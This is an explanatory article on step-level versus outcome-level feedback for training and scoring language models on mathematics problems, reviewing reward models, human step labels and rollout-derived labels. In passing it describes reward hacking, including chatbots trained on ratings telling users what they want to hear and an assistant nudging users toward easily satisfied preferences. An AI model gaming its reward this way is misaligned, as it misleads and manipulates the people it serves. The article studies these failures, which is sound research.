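# Step-level feedback in mathematical reasoning and the case for keeping outcomes out of it

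## Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a mathematics problem, and the people who train it can give feedback on either the reasoning or the answer. *Outcome supervision* bases feedback only on the final result, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. Researchers in mathematical reasoning compare the two mainly because they want more reliable solutions. AI safety researchers took up the distinction because a system that learns from the results of its actions may find unwanted ways of getting good results, and feedback on individual steps might remove the incentive to do so.

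Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give a small example of how far feedback on answers and feedback on steps can diverge. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model first correctly multiplies three outings by two masks to get six masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies six by two to get 12, which is the correct answer.

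A grader who looks only at answers gives full marks, because the final answer of 12 is correct. A grader who reads the steps accepts the first line but rejects the second, which describes a day as having two days in it. The multiplication in that line is right, and a generous reader can guess what the sentence should have been, but as written it is false. Uesato and colleagues deliberately chose a bad example, from a model they had trained only on whether its final answers were correct. That training did not reward the model for writing steps a reader could follow.

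Their problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can check an answer by matching strings. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems whose final answer the model gets wrong. A trace is the full written sequence of steps, including the final answer. Among the problems with a correct final answer, *trace error* is the share whose trace contains at least one wrong step. Human readers have to find those steps. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and misses 200, and readers then find a wrong step in 40 of the 800 traces that end correctly. Final-answer error is 20% and trace error is 5%. The face-mask solution would count towards trace error only. Uesato and colleagues restrict trace error to correct answers because solutions with wrong answers are easy to filter out. A false step behind a right answer passes that filter,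 and a pupil who studies the solution will learn the false step.

Error rates on school problems no longer show how capable AI is at mathematics. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By August, AI had also helped to solve three problems from standing lists of open problems, according to METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). The older experiments are still useful because they compare different kinds of feedback on the same problems.

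### Rewards and returns

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by trial. The model is called a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action from the situation so far, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Uesato and colleagues treat each step of a solution as one action, so their policy chooses the next step based on the problem and the steps so far. A *reward* is a number that rates an action or the situation it leads to. After the policy acts, an algorithm uses the rewards to adjust it so that it earns more of them. Nobody supplies the right action in advance, which is the main difference from learning on labelled examples.

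The algorithm normally maximizes the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards from a given step $t$ to the end:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the difference between reward and return with a drone that relays radio signals. The drone earns a high immediate reward by hovering over a crowd, but then its battery dies. Leaving to recharge means giving up some immediate reward, but may lead to a higher return.

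In training for reasoning, $\gamma$ is often 1, so the return is a plain sum of rewards. If the face-mask solution gets a reward of 1 for matching the key and 0 for each line before the answer, the return is 1 at every line, and training reinforces the false line as much as a true one. A reader's marks on each step would distinguish the two. But marking steps does not by itself stop credit from flowing backwards, because as long as the algorithm sums rewards, each step is also credited with the marks given to later steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop summing rewards this way.

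### Models that give the marks

Matching an answer against a key takes no judgement, but most other feedback does, and people cannot read every solution a policy writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict the marks, and use its output as the reward. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct, while a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step.

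In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, the ORM and the PRM both judged every step "correct" or "incorrect", but they had learned from different labels. In an ORM's training data, every step of a solution carries the same label, 1 if the final answer matched the key and 0 if it did not. In a PRM's data, each step's label records whether the reasoning is right up to that point. The face-mask solution would be labeled 1, 1, 1 in an ORM's data and 1, 0, 0 in a PRM's, where every step from the first mistake onward counts as wrong.

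Both usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit the labels. For a solution with $K$ steps, where $p_i$ is the probability of "correct" that the model gives at step $i$ and $y_i$ is the label there, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[ y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \right].$$

The labels $y_i$ can differ from step to step for a PRM, but for an ORM they are one number repeated $K$ times (many versions repeat it at every token, or word fragment, and average the loss). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the contrast as whether the answer ends up correct versus whether the reasoning steps are sound. An ORM may still learn a good deal about steps, because in arithmetic a false step tends to make the answer wrong.

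Reward models can also be used without changing the policy. In *best-of-N sampling*, the policy writes $N$ solutions to one problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring solution is kept. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 solutions per problem, summed the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer, and kept the top-scoring solution from the group with the largest total. This lowered final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with simply keeping the top-scoring solution overall. A PRM returns a list of scores for each solution, so there must also be a way to combine them into one. Lambert's options include the average and the minimum. If a PRM gave the three lines of the face-mask solution 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the minimum would be 0.1, and the solution would rank below any other whose lowest step score was higher.

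No scorer is perfect, and training and selection both favour whatever scores well, even by mistake. *Reward hacking* is getting high reward through behaviour that the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of chatbots that learn from human ratings to tell users what they would like to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, warns that best-of-N sampling, which picks the top-scoring response, can make reward hacking worse when the reward model is flawed. The face-mask solution is at most a borderline case of reward hacking. It earned full reward despite containing a false line, but a true line would have earned just as much.

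### Three things called an outcome

So far, "outcome" has meant a final answer that matches a key. To check this, someone must already have the answer, and the check involves nothing beyond the text of the solution.

"Outcome" can also mean the end of a simulated continuation. A program has a model complete an unfinished solution many times and counts how many of these completions, called *rollouts*, end well. The count indicates where a step leads, though only in simulation. In mathematics, "ending well" again means matching the answer key. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes step labels from rollouts as still anchored to the final answer.

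An outcome can also be an event in the world, such as an email reaching its recipient, a program deleting a file, or a customer changing her mind. The safety argument concerns these events, whereas work on process supervision in mathematics usually concerns answer keys and rollouts. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant trained for the total satisfaction of its users, which might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Nothing similar can happen in GSM8K, because a line of arithmetic cannot alter the answer key. Uesato and colleagues also expect feedback on answers and feedback on steps to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. A bad step in a calculation usually makes the answer worse, while manipulating a user may well raise the rating. Applying results from arithmetic to the safety question therefore requires an extra argument.

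"Process supervision" can mean quite different practices in the two fields. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a version whose central rule is that no training signal may pass through a period when the system acts in the world and the consequences unfold. Suppose an AI thinks for five hours, without anyone seeing its thoughts, and then proposes sending an email. This counts as process-based if the AI had no contact with the outside world during those hours and auditors rate the proposal before anyone carries it out. Few people who work on mathematical reasoning would use the term for a method that leaves the reasoning unread.

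Part of the trouble is that what counts as process and what counts as outcome depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Uesato and colleagues treat each line of text as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the policy receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could take into account, so a full page of algebra may be a single step. Byrnes's first reaction to the idea was that each printed step is itself the outcome of hidden thinking, so the label "process-based" seemed to him "almost a shell game". Uesato and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a written trace need not reflect the computation inside the network.

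### What gets the score, and what the score rests on

Methods that score steps can get those scores from different sources. Uesato and colleagues point out that a human grader rating an intermediate step may be judging the step itself or relying on how it turned out.

A reader who judges the false line about Tyrion by what it says will mark it wrong, but a program that labels it by rollouts will very probably mark it right, because the line already contains the number 12 and nearly every continuation will copy that number as the answer. A PRM can learn from either kind of label. A label is an *outcome-derived step label* if it comes from how rollouts or whole solutions end, and an *outcome-free step label* if someone or something assigns it without checking any final answer or later consequence.

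The usual names do not mark this difference. Lambert would call a model a PRM whenever its training loss uses a label for each step, even if those labels come from rollouts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reserves the term for models that judge whether a step is correct, but notes in a footnote that other papers use it for an estimate of the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer. Such an estimate is close to a *value function* in reinforcement learning, which predicts future return. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts step labels by who produces them, into human, automated and semi-automated. These categories are a useful guide to cost, but they don't show what evidence a label is based on. An automated label may come from rollouts or from another model that reads the step, and a human annotator may have access to the solution key.

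*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the separation about as far as possible, scoring every step using only evidence about results. Its model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, and then judges each step and the solution as a whole. Training rewards only the overall verdict, by comparing it with the known result. The step verdicts receive no direct supervision, but they serve as step labels after training. The method relies on the model's overall verdict being right more often when it has followed the steps properly, which seems plausible for mathematics.

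That may be a good trade for someone who only wants better solutions, since answer keys cost less than expert readers. Farquhar and colleagues have a different concern. They want rewards on single steps, but they exclude rewards that depend on observing what an action led to. They note that this rules out several existing ways to generate step-level feedback automatically.

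## Step labels from human readers

People can judge a step of reasoning as they read it, so human labels seem a natural source of step-level feedback that keeps outcomes out. DeepMind researchers collected such labels for school problems in 2022, and OpenAI researchers collected far more for competition problems in 2023. The models are long out of date, but later work still uses both projects' labelling rules and OpenAI's data. In both projects, the readers had more help from known answers than the phrase "human step labels" suggests.

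### From a marked mistake to a score

Labeling steps requires first deciding where each step ends. Most projects cut the text at line breaks, which works badly when one model starts a new line after every clause and another puts a whole argument into one paragraph. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a language model to re-divide the solutions before experts read them.

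The reader then looks for the first major mistake. Uesato and colleagues defined this as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step from that point on counts as incorrect, so the reader can label the whole solution with a single mark.

Counting every step after a mistake as wrong is a convention. Suppose a step gives x = 2 where the right value is 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number, and Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether such steps are correct. They asked their experts to identify only the earliest error. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) left the later steps unlabelled, which also simplified its comparison with outcome supervision. For a correct solution, step labels then carry the same information as answer labels, and for an incorrect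 one they add only the location of the first mistake.

One of their problems makes a short example. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a model writes:

1. Call the numerator $x$, so the denominator is $3x-7$.
2. Then $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$.
3. So $5x = 2(3x-7)$.
4. So $5x = 6x-7$.
5. So $x = 7$.

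Step 4 should end in 14, not 7. The DeepMind rule labels the steps 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, even though step 5 follows from step 4. The OpenAI rule labels the first four steps 1, 1, 1, 0 and leaves step 5 unlabelled. A PRM trained on many such solutions with the cross-entropy loss described earlier might score these steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20. The minimum is 0.10 and the product is about 0.018. If a correct solution scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, its minimum is 0.95 and its product is about 0.84, so it ranks higher by either measure.

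The product has a justification in probability theory. The chance that all $K$ steps are correct is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{step } i \text{ correct} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,i-1 \text{ correct}).$$

If labelling stops at the first mistake, every labelled step has only correct steps before it, so the PRM learns to estimate the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. Under the DeepMind rule, a label of 1 means that all the steps so far are correct. The score at the last step therefore estimates the probability that the whole solution is correct, and multiplying the step scores would count doubt about an early step several times.

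Multiplying step scores penalizes longer solutions. Twenty steps at 0.97 each multiply to 0.54, and four steps at 0.90 multiply to 0.66, so the product favours the shorter solution, while the minimum favours the longer one. Lightman and colleagues noted this bias but found that the choice made little difference. They tried both methods with two ways of treating ambiguous steps, and all four versions picked a solution with the right answer on 77.4% to 78.2% of test problems.

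### The first full comparison

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of process-based and outcome-based feedback on a task in ordinary language. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K using each kind. For process-based feedback, the model learned to imitate the worked solutions that people had written for the dataset. For outcome-based feedback, they used reinforcement learning (RL) on answers alone. The model saw five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained on those whose answers matched the key. The researchers ran five rounds of this and kept the best. Imitation used hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, while answer-only RL used between one and four, enough for the answer.

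Of the 91 people who applied to label solution steps, 21 passed a qualifying test. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, the researchers had 1,560 annotated solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. At test time, they selected from the solver's 96 solutions to each problem using either a reward model or *majority voting*, which takes the most common answer.

| Training of the solver | Choice among samples | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
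|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only RL | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answer-only RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation of human steps | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation of human steps | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then RL on the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then RL on the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

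Without a reward model, the share of wrong answers was nearly the same after imitation (22.3%) and answer-only RL (23.5%). But among solutions that reached the right answer, readers found a wrong step in 11.4% after imitation and 19.8% after answer-only RL, the training that produced the face-mask solution.

The ranges in the last column should be read with caution. Two people read each solution, and the low end counts an error only if both saw one, while the high end counts it if either did. They agreed on 87% of solutions, but much of that agreement would happen by chance when most solutions are fine. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. On the training solutions, where readers looked for the first wrong step, kappa was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of solution, since a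 wrong answer usually comes from an obvious mistake, whereas a flaw behind a right answer can be a matter of opinion. Two hundred solutions per model are too few to rank the lowest trace errors in the table against each other. Even the ranges around 11.4% and 19.8% overlap, though the gap reappears when an ORM does the choosing.

The lowest rates for both kinds of error, 12.7% and 3.4%, came from a system whose reward model was trained only on final answers. To test whether an ORM assessed more than the answer, Uesato and colleagues compared its predictions for individual steps with both sets of labels. The predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels used to train the ORM only 77% of the time. The ORM also agreed more with the human labels on the last step alone. The two sets of labels differ there only for solutions that reach the right answer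 through faulty reasoning, so the ORM must have tended to mark such solutions down.

Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that a model can predict whether an answer is right either by working out the answer internally or by checking whether the steps make sense, and that checking is probably easier to learn. Checking the steps works only if bad steps usually lead to wrong answers, which is more likely in mathematics than elsewhere, so they warn against generalizing from the result.

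The ORM was useful in training too. They took the model that had seen only five worked examples and trained it against an ORM instead of the answer key. This cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. In their RL on the PRM, each step was a separate episode. The program drew 96 candidates for the next step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there, so later scores didn't affect the choice.

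### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues suspected that school arithmetic and 1,560 labelled solutions were not a fair test of step labels. They switched to MATH, a collection of competition problems, used models built on GPT-4, and paid for far more labels. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get enough training problems, they took 4,500 from MATH's test set, which left 500 for evaluation.

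The labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A *neutral* step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A *positive* step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is *negative*. In the first phase, labellers rated several alternatives for each next step and could write their own when all were bad. This was slow, and some solutions accumulated reasonable steps without getting closer to an answer. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, the solver wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

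To evaluate a reward model, the researchers had one fixed solver write up to 1,860 solutions per problem and counted how often the top-scoring solution had the right answer. The PRM reached 78.2%, much better than the ORM, which did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent American science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM got 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, evidently because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it rated highly. The PRM showed no such decline.

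That comparison was not quite fair, as Lightman and colleagues explain. The ORM had trained on about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the PRM had trained mostly on failed ones. Grading by the answer key had also marked some faulty solutions as correct, which may have held the ORM back. Repeating the experiment with new human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used the large PRM to label solutions for training much smaller models. These models learned from identical solutions with one of three kinds of label: a verdict on each step, a single verdict from the large PRM on the whole solution, or a check of the final answer against the answer key. The models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on the large PRM's single verdict also did better than those trained on the answer key. The researchers attributed this to solutions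 that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which only the answer-key check marks as correct.

This may also explain why DeepMind found so little difference in final answers. In the small-scale experiments, a few step labels did about as well as many answer labels, and step labels did better only as their number grew. The DeepMind PRM was trained on 1,560 labelled solutions.

Labellers' time was limited, so Lightman and colleagues chose which solutions to show them. They looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly but whose final answers did not match the key. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these, whereas labelling an obvious error that it already rejects is of little use. They retrained the PRM after each of ten rounds and searched again. In the small-scale setting, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times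 as data-efficient as random selection. Retraining the selector during the process was unstable there, for reasons they could not find, and brought no gain.

Lightman and colleagues state that they did not use reinforcement learning to improve the solver, and their results concern only how well a reward model chooses among finished solutions. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), is easy to misread on this point because it describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". It also credits the method with a negative *alignment tax*, meaning that the safer method also performs better. The experiments support the performance claim for selecting solutions in mathematics. They did not test what happens when a policy is trained to maximize the PRM's score, and OpenAI said it was unknown how well the results would generalize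 beyond mathematics.

### What the readers knew about the answer

Neither project's labels were independent of outcomes, if "outcome" means whether the final answer matches a key. DeepMind's annotators could see GSM8K's reference solution. OpenAI's labellers were given the correct final answer, which could help them notice when they had misunderstood a problem, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

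Researchers also used final answers to choose which solutions people read. Uesato and colleagues had a small labelling budget and used it on problems where the solver's majority answer was wrong. Lightman and colleagues deliberately searched for solutions with wrong answers, so only 13.2% of the solutions in their second phase reached the correct answer, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. The DeepMind PRM's dataset was so small that training started from the finished ORM, which had been trained on answer labels. Comparing the two models therefore compares answer labels alone with answer labels plus some human step labels.

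How much the use of answers matters depends on the purpose of the labels. The answer key helps in building a good checker. Knowing the answer does not make a reader accept an error such as the line that puts two days in a day, and choosing solutions by their answers changes which steps get labels but not the correct label for a given step. Using the key also does not affect the safety argument, because a policy cannot change a textbook answer by what it writes. But these experiments do not show that people can label steps well when nobody knows the answer, which is when step labels would be most valuable.

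The limited evidence on that point is discouraging. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in solutions to competition problems. Although the annotators did not have to solve the problems, they hesitated whenever they were unsure of the correct approach, which reduced the speed and quality of their work. The researchers then gave them the reference solutions. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave their experts official solutions from the start in *Hard2Verify*.

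### Harder problems

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions by open models from 2024, in which experts marked the first error. It also tests the assumption behind DeepMind's ORM result, that bad steps rarely lead to right answers. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.5% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH had at least one faulty step, as did 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. Some of these faults are missing justifications rather than false statements, and a stricter reader will find more of them. Even so, the assumption seems to hold only on easy problems, and grading hard problems by final answer accepts a lot of bad reasoning.

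The experts disagreed more as well. Three of them read each solution, and if they differed, a fourth and fifth read it too. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of solutions, usually because no three readers agreed and rarely because the readers accepted every step of a solution with a wrong answer. The benchmark may therefore lack some of the hardest cases.

Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K, and it averaged 56.5 on *ProcessBench*, where the score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions. The best of the five other open PRMs they tested reached 42.1. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 when they asked it to find the first mistake, even though nobody had trained it on step labels for this test.

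A PRM can be good at finding mistakes without being good at picking right answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared PRMs trained on human labels with PRMs trained on automatic ones. The model trained on the human labels in PRM800K located errors best, despite having the least training data. But when it chose among eight solutions, it picked the right answer 64.9% of the time on average, below majority voting (66.2%) and the automatically labelled models it was compared with on the same new data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the test, which counts right answers with bad reasoning as correct, so a PRM can lose points for rejecting them. The differences are small, but they weaken the case for judging step labels by the final answers they help to select, as Lightman and colleagues did.

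Proofs often have no short answer by which to select solutions, and labelling their steps takes a long time. *Hard2Verify* covers solutions by three leading models of 2025 to recent Olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. Labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with three rounds of review, took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours. The labels were also much harder to predict than those in *ProcessBench*. A leading open PRM scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker general models failed mostly by accepting nearly every step.

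In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model, one on PRM800K and one on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The PRM800K version scored higher on *ProcessBench*, with 83.0 against 74.9, but did worse on the other four benchmarks. It was little better than chance at choosing among proofs of problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. Four commercial models prompted without further training, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 79.8 and 84.9 on *ProcessBench*, about level with the PRM800K version. On *Hard2Verify*, they judged whole solutions with a balanced accuracy of 81 to 86%, against 63% for the PRM800K version. PRM800K's labels, which come from competition problems with short answers, evidently teach a model to check that kind of problem and carry over only partly to proofs.

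Some projects now use people to audit labels instead of writing them all. *ProofVerifier* (2026) keeps proofs on which several language models agree and has people check samples from each part of the collection. This took fewer than 100 hours, less than a twelfth of the effort of full annotation. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), people still make the final judgement, but they may see an official solution along with models' guesses about the first error. They are told not to trust the guesses by default.

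## Step labels computed from final answers

When experts take 16 minutes to label a step, few projects can label many steps that way. If a problem has a known answer, the labels can come from rollouts instead. A program checks whether each simulated continuation reaches that answer, so nobody has to read the step.

### Finishing the solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, built a PRM for GSM8K and MATH this way. To label step $i$, they cut the solution off after that step and hand the remainder to a model they call the completer. The completer writes $N$ continuations, each ending in some answer $a_j$, and a program compares these with the known answer $a^*$. The *soft label* is the fraction that match:

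$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation matches and 0 if none does. A PRM can learn from either with the same cross-entropy loss used for human labels.

Take the earlier problem about a fraction whose numerator is 14. The model's fourth step wrongly turned $5x = 2(3x-7)$ into $5x = 6x-7$. With $N = 8$, the rollouts might come out like this:

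| Step | Rollouts reaching 14 | Soft label | Hard label | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The denominator is $3x-7$ | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | correct |
| 2. $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$ | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | correct |
| 3. $5x = 2(3x-7)$ | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | correct |
| 4. $5x = 6x-7$ | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | wrong |
| 5. $x = 7$ | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | after the first error |

Six of the continuations from step 4 reach $x = 7$. The other two substitute 7 into the fraction, get 7/14 instead of 2/5, go back to the expansion and reach the correct answer, $x = 14$. Those two are enough to give the false step a hard label of 1, so the labels place the first error one step late.

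Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models and labelled the steps with a 7-billion-parameter completer and $N = 8$. This gave about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They trained on hard labels because a language model can then learn the task as a choice between two ordinary output tokens. When the PRM chose among 256 solutions by a 67-billion-parameter model, it picked a correct answer on 47.0% of the MATH test problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. In their tests on MATH, it also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to four times as much data and to the mismatch between PRM800K's GPT-4 solutions and those of the open models they were scoring.

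### Correctness and value

A human reader who marks a step judges whether it is right, given the problem and the steps before it. Rollouts measure something else. Let $s_i$ stand for the problem together with the first $i$ steps, and let $\pi$ be the model that continues from there. The soft label estimates

$$V^{\pi}(s_i) = P(\text{final answer} = a^* \mid s_i,\ \pi \text{ writes the rest}),$$

which is the *value* of the partial solution. Correctness depends only on the text, while value also depends on who finishes it.

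A stronger completer might check its result every time and recover from the error in step 4 in seven continuations out of eight. Step 4 would then get a soft label of 0.875, the same as the correct first step, so the stronger completer would make the label worse in this case.

The opposite error arises on hard problems. Suppose an Olympiad solution opens with a correct substitution, but the completer can finish from there only one time in fifty. The probability that all eight continuations fail is $0.98^8$, or about 85%, and in that case both kinds of label for the correct step will be 0.

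More rollouts do not solve this, at least for hard labels. A hard label comes out as 1 with probability

$$P(y^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1 - V)^N.$$

With 64 rollouts instead of eight, the correct substitution is labelled 1 about 73% of the time, up from 15%. But a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten is also labelled 1 more often, up from 57% to over 99%. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer matched 86% of the hand labels at $N = 4$, but agreement fell as $N$ grew, which they attributed to wrong steps that had led to right answers. Soft labels kept getting closer to the hand labels as $N$ grew, although PRMs trained on soft and hard labels performed about equally well.

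They also found that labels got much worse if the completer had not been trained on the questions beforehand, and suggested doing that training first. A completer trained on a problem will seldom fail after a correct step, but it may also reach the right answer despite a wrong one.

Both errors can persist in a trained PRM. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from a PRM trained on hard labels. In one solution, a step correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23, but the PRM gives it 40 points out of 100, after giving 91 to a similar conversion just before it. In another solution, a step wrongly treats 481, which is 13 times 37, as a prime number, and the PRM gives it 89 points.

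### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Labelling every step by rollouts takes a lot of compute. A solution with 16 steps needs 128 continuations at $N = 8$, and most of them confirm that early steps are fine. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the number of continuations with OmegaPRM. Since a PRM needs labels only up to the first mistake, they look for that mistake by binary search. They cut a wrong solution in the middle and run rollouts from there. If any continuation succeeds, they look in the second half, and if none does, they look in the first. Sixteen steps then need about four rounds of rollouts, or 32 continuations.

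The search assumes that nobody recovers from a mistake and that a correct beginning always yields at least one success. In the fraction example, a cut after step 4 yields two successes, so the search continues and selects step 5.

OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts instead of throwing them away. Each one that ended in a wrong answer is another solution with a mistake somewhere in it, and all of them together form a tree of shared beginnings and different endings. To choose the next rollout $r$ to search, starting from a partial solution $s$, the program combines a bonus for rarely visited parts of the tree with the priority

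$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{1-\mathrm{MC}(s)}\,\beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L},$$

where $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the soft label of $s$ and $\mathrm{len}(r)$ is the length of the rollout in tokens. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. A wrong rollout of 500 tokens has priority 0.83 if seven of eight continuations from the same point succeeded, but 0.49 if only one did. The formula thus favours surprising failures, much as Lightman and colleagues sent their labellers convincing wrong answers.

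With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which Luo and colleagues used a tenth. Their headline result is a rise from 51% to 69.4% on MATH for a Gemini Pro model, but most of that gain came from majority voting over 64 solutions, which reached 67.2% without the PRM. Weighting the votes by the PRM's scores added 2.2 points. Weighting them by the scores of a PRM trained on PRM800K instead gave 67.6%.

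### How well rollout labels locate errors

Zhang and colleagues also started with rollout labels, on about 500,000 problems with known answers. The resulting PRMs could not beat majority voting and were poor at finding mistakes, so the researchers set out to compare sources of labels. They labelled one collection of 860,000 solutions twice, once by rollouts and once by asking a general 72-billion-parameter model to judge each step. They also trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s published labels and on PRM800K. The scores below come from *ProcessBench*, whose four sets of problems run from easy to hard:

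| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (new) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human readers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The new rollout labels did best on school problems. On the two Olympiad-level sets, they scored less than half as well as human labels and well below the labels a model judge gave the same solutions. This drop would be expected if value and correctness diverge on hard problems, where completers fail even after correct steps. But the two PRMs trained on rollout labels failed in different ways. On OlympiadBench, the one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels accepted 94% of the sound solutions but located only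 7% of the errors. The one trained on the new labels located 13% of the errors but wrongly flagged more than half of the sound solutions.

Zheng and colleagues had suspected two causes when other PRMs trained on rollouts did badly. The labels depend heavily on the model that wrote the continuations, so they may not carry over to other models' solutions. A right answer is also weak evidence that the steps before it are correct, especially on hard problems. *ProcessBench* has 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, like the face-mask solution. Averaged over the four sets, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

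PRMs trained on rollouts may behave much like ORMs. Zhang and colleagues found that several open PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Conversely, an ORM they had trained earlier scored 38.9 on *ProcessBench* when they applied it step by step, compared with 31.5 for *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM, though the ORM was ten times larger.

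How to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. Multiplying values makes little sense, because each one already accounts for the whole solution so far. When Zhang and colleagues ranked finished solutions, the last score alone worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on human or model judgement.

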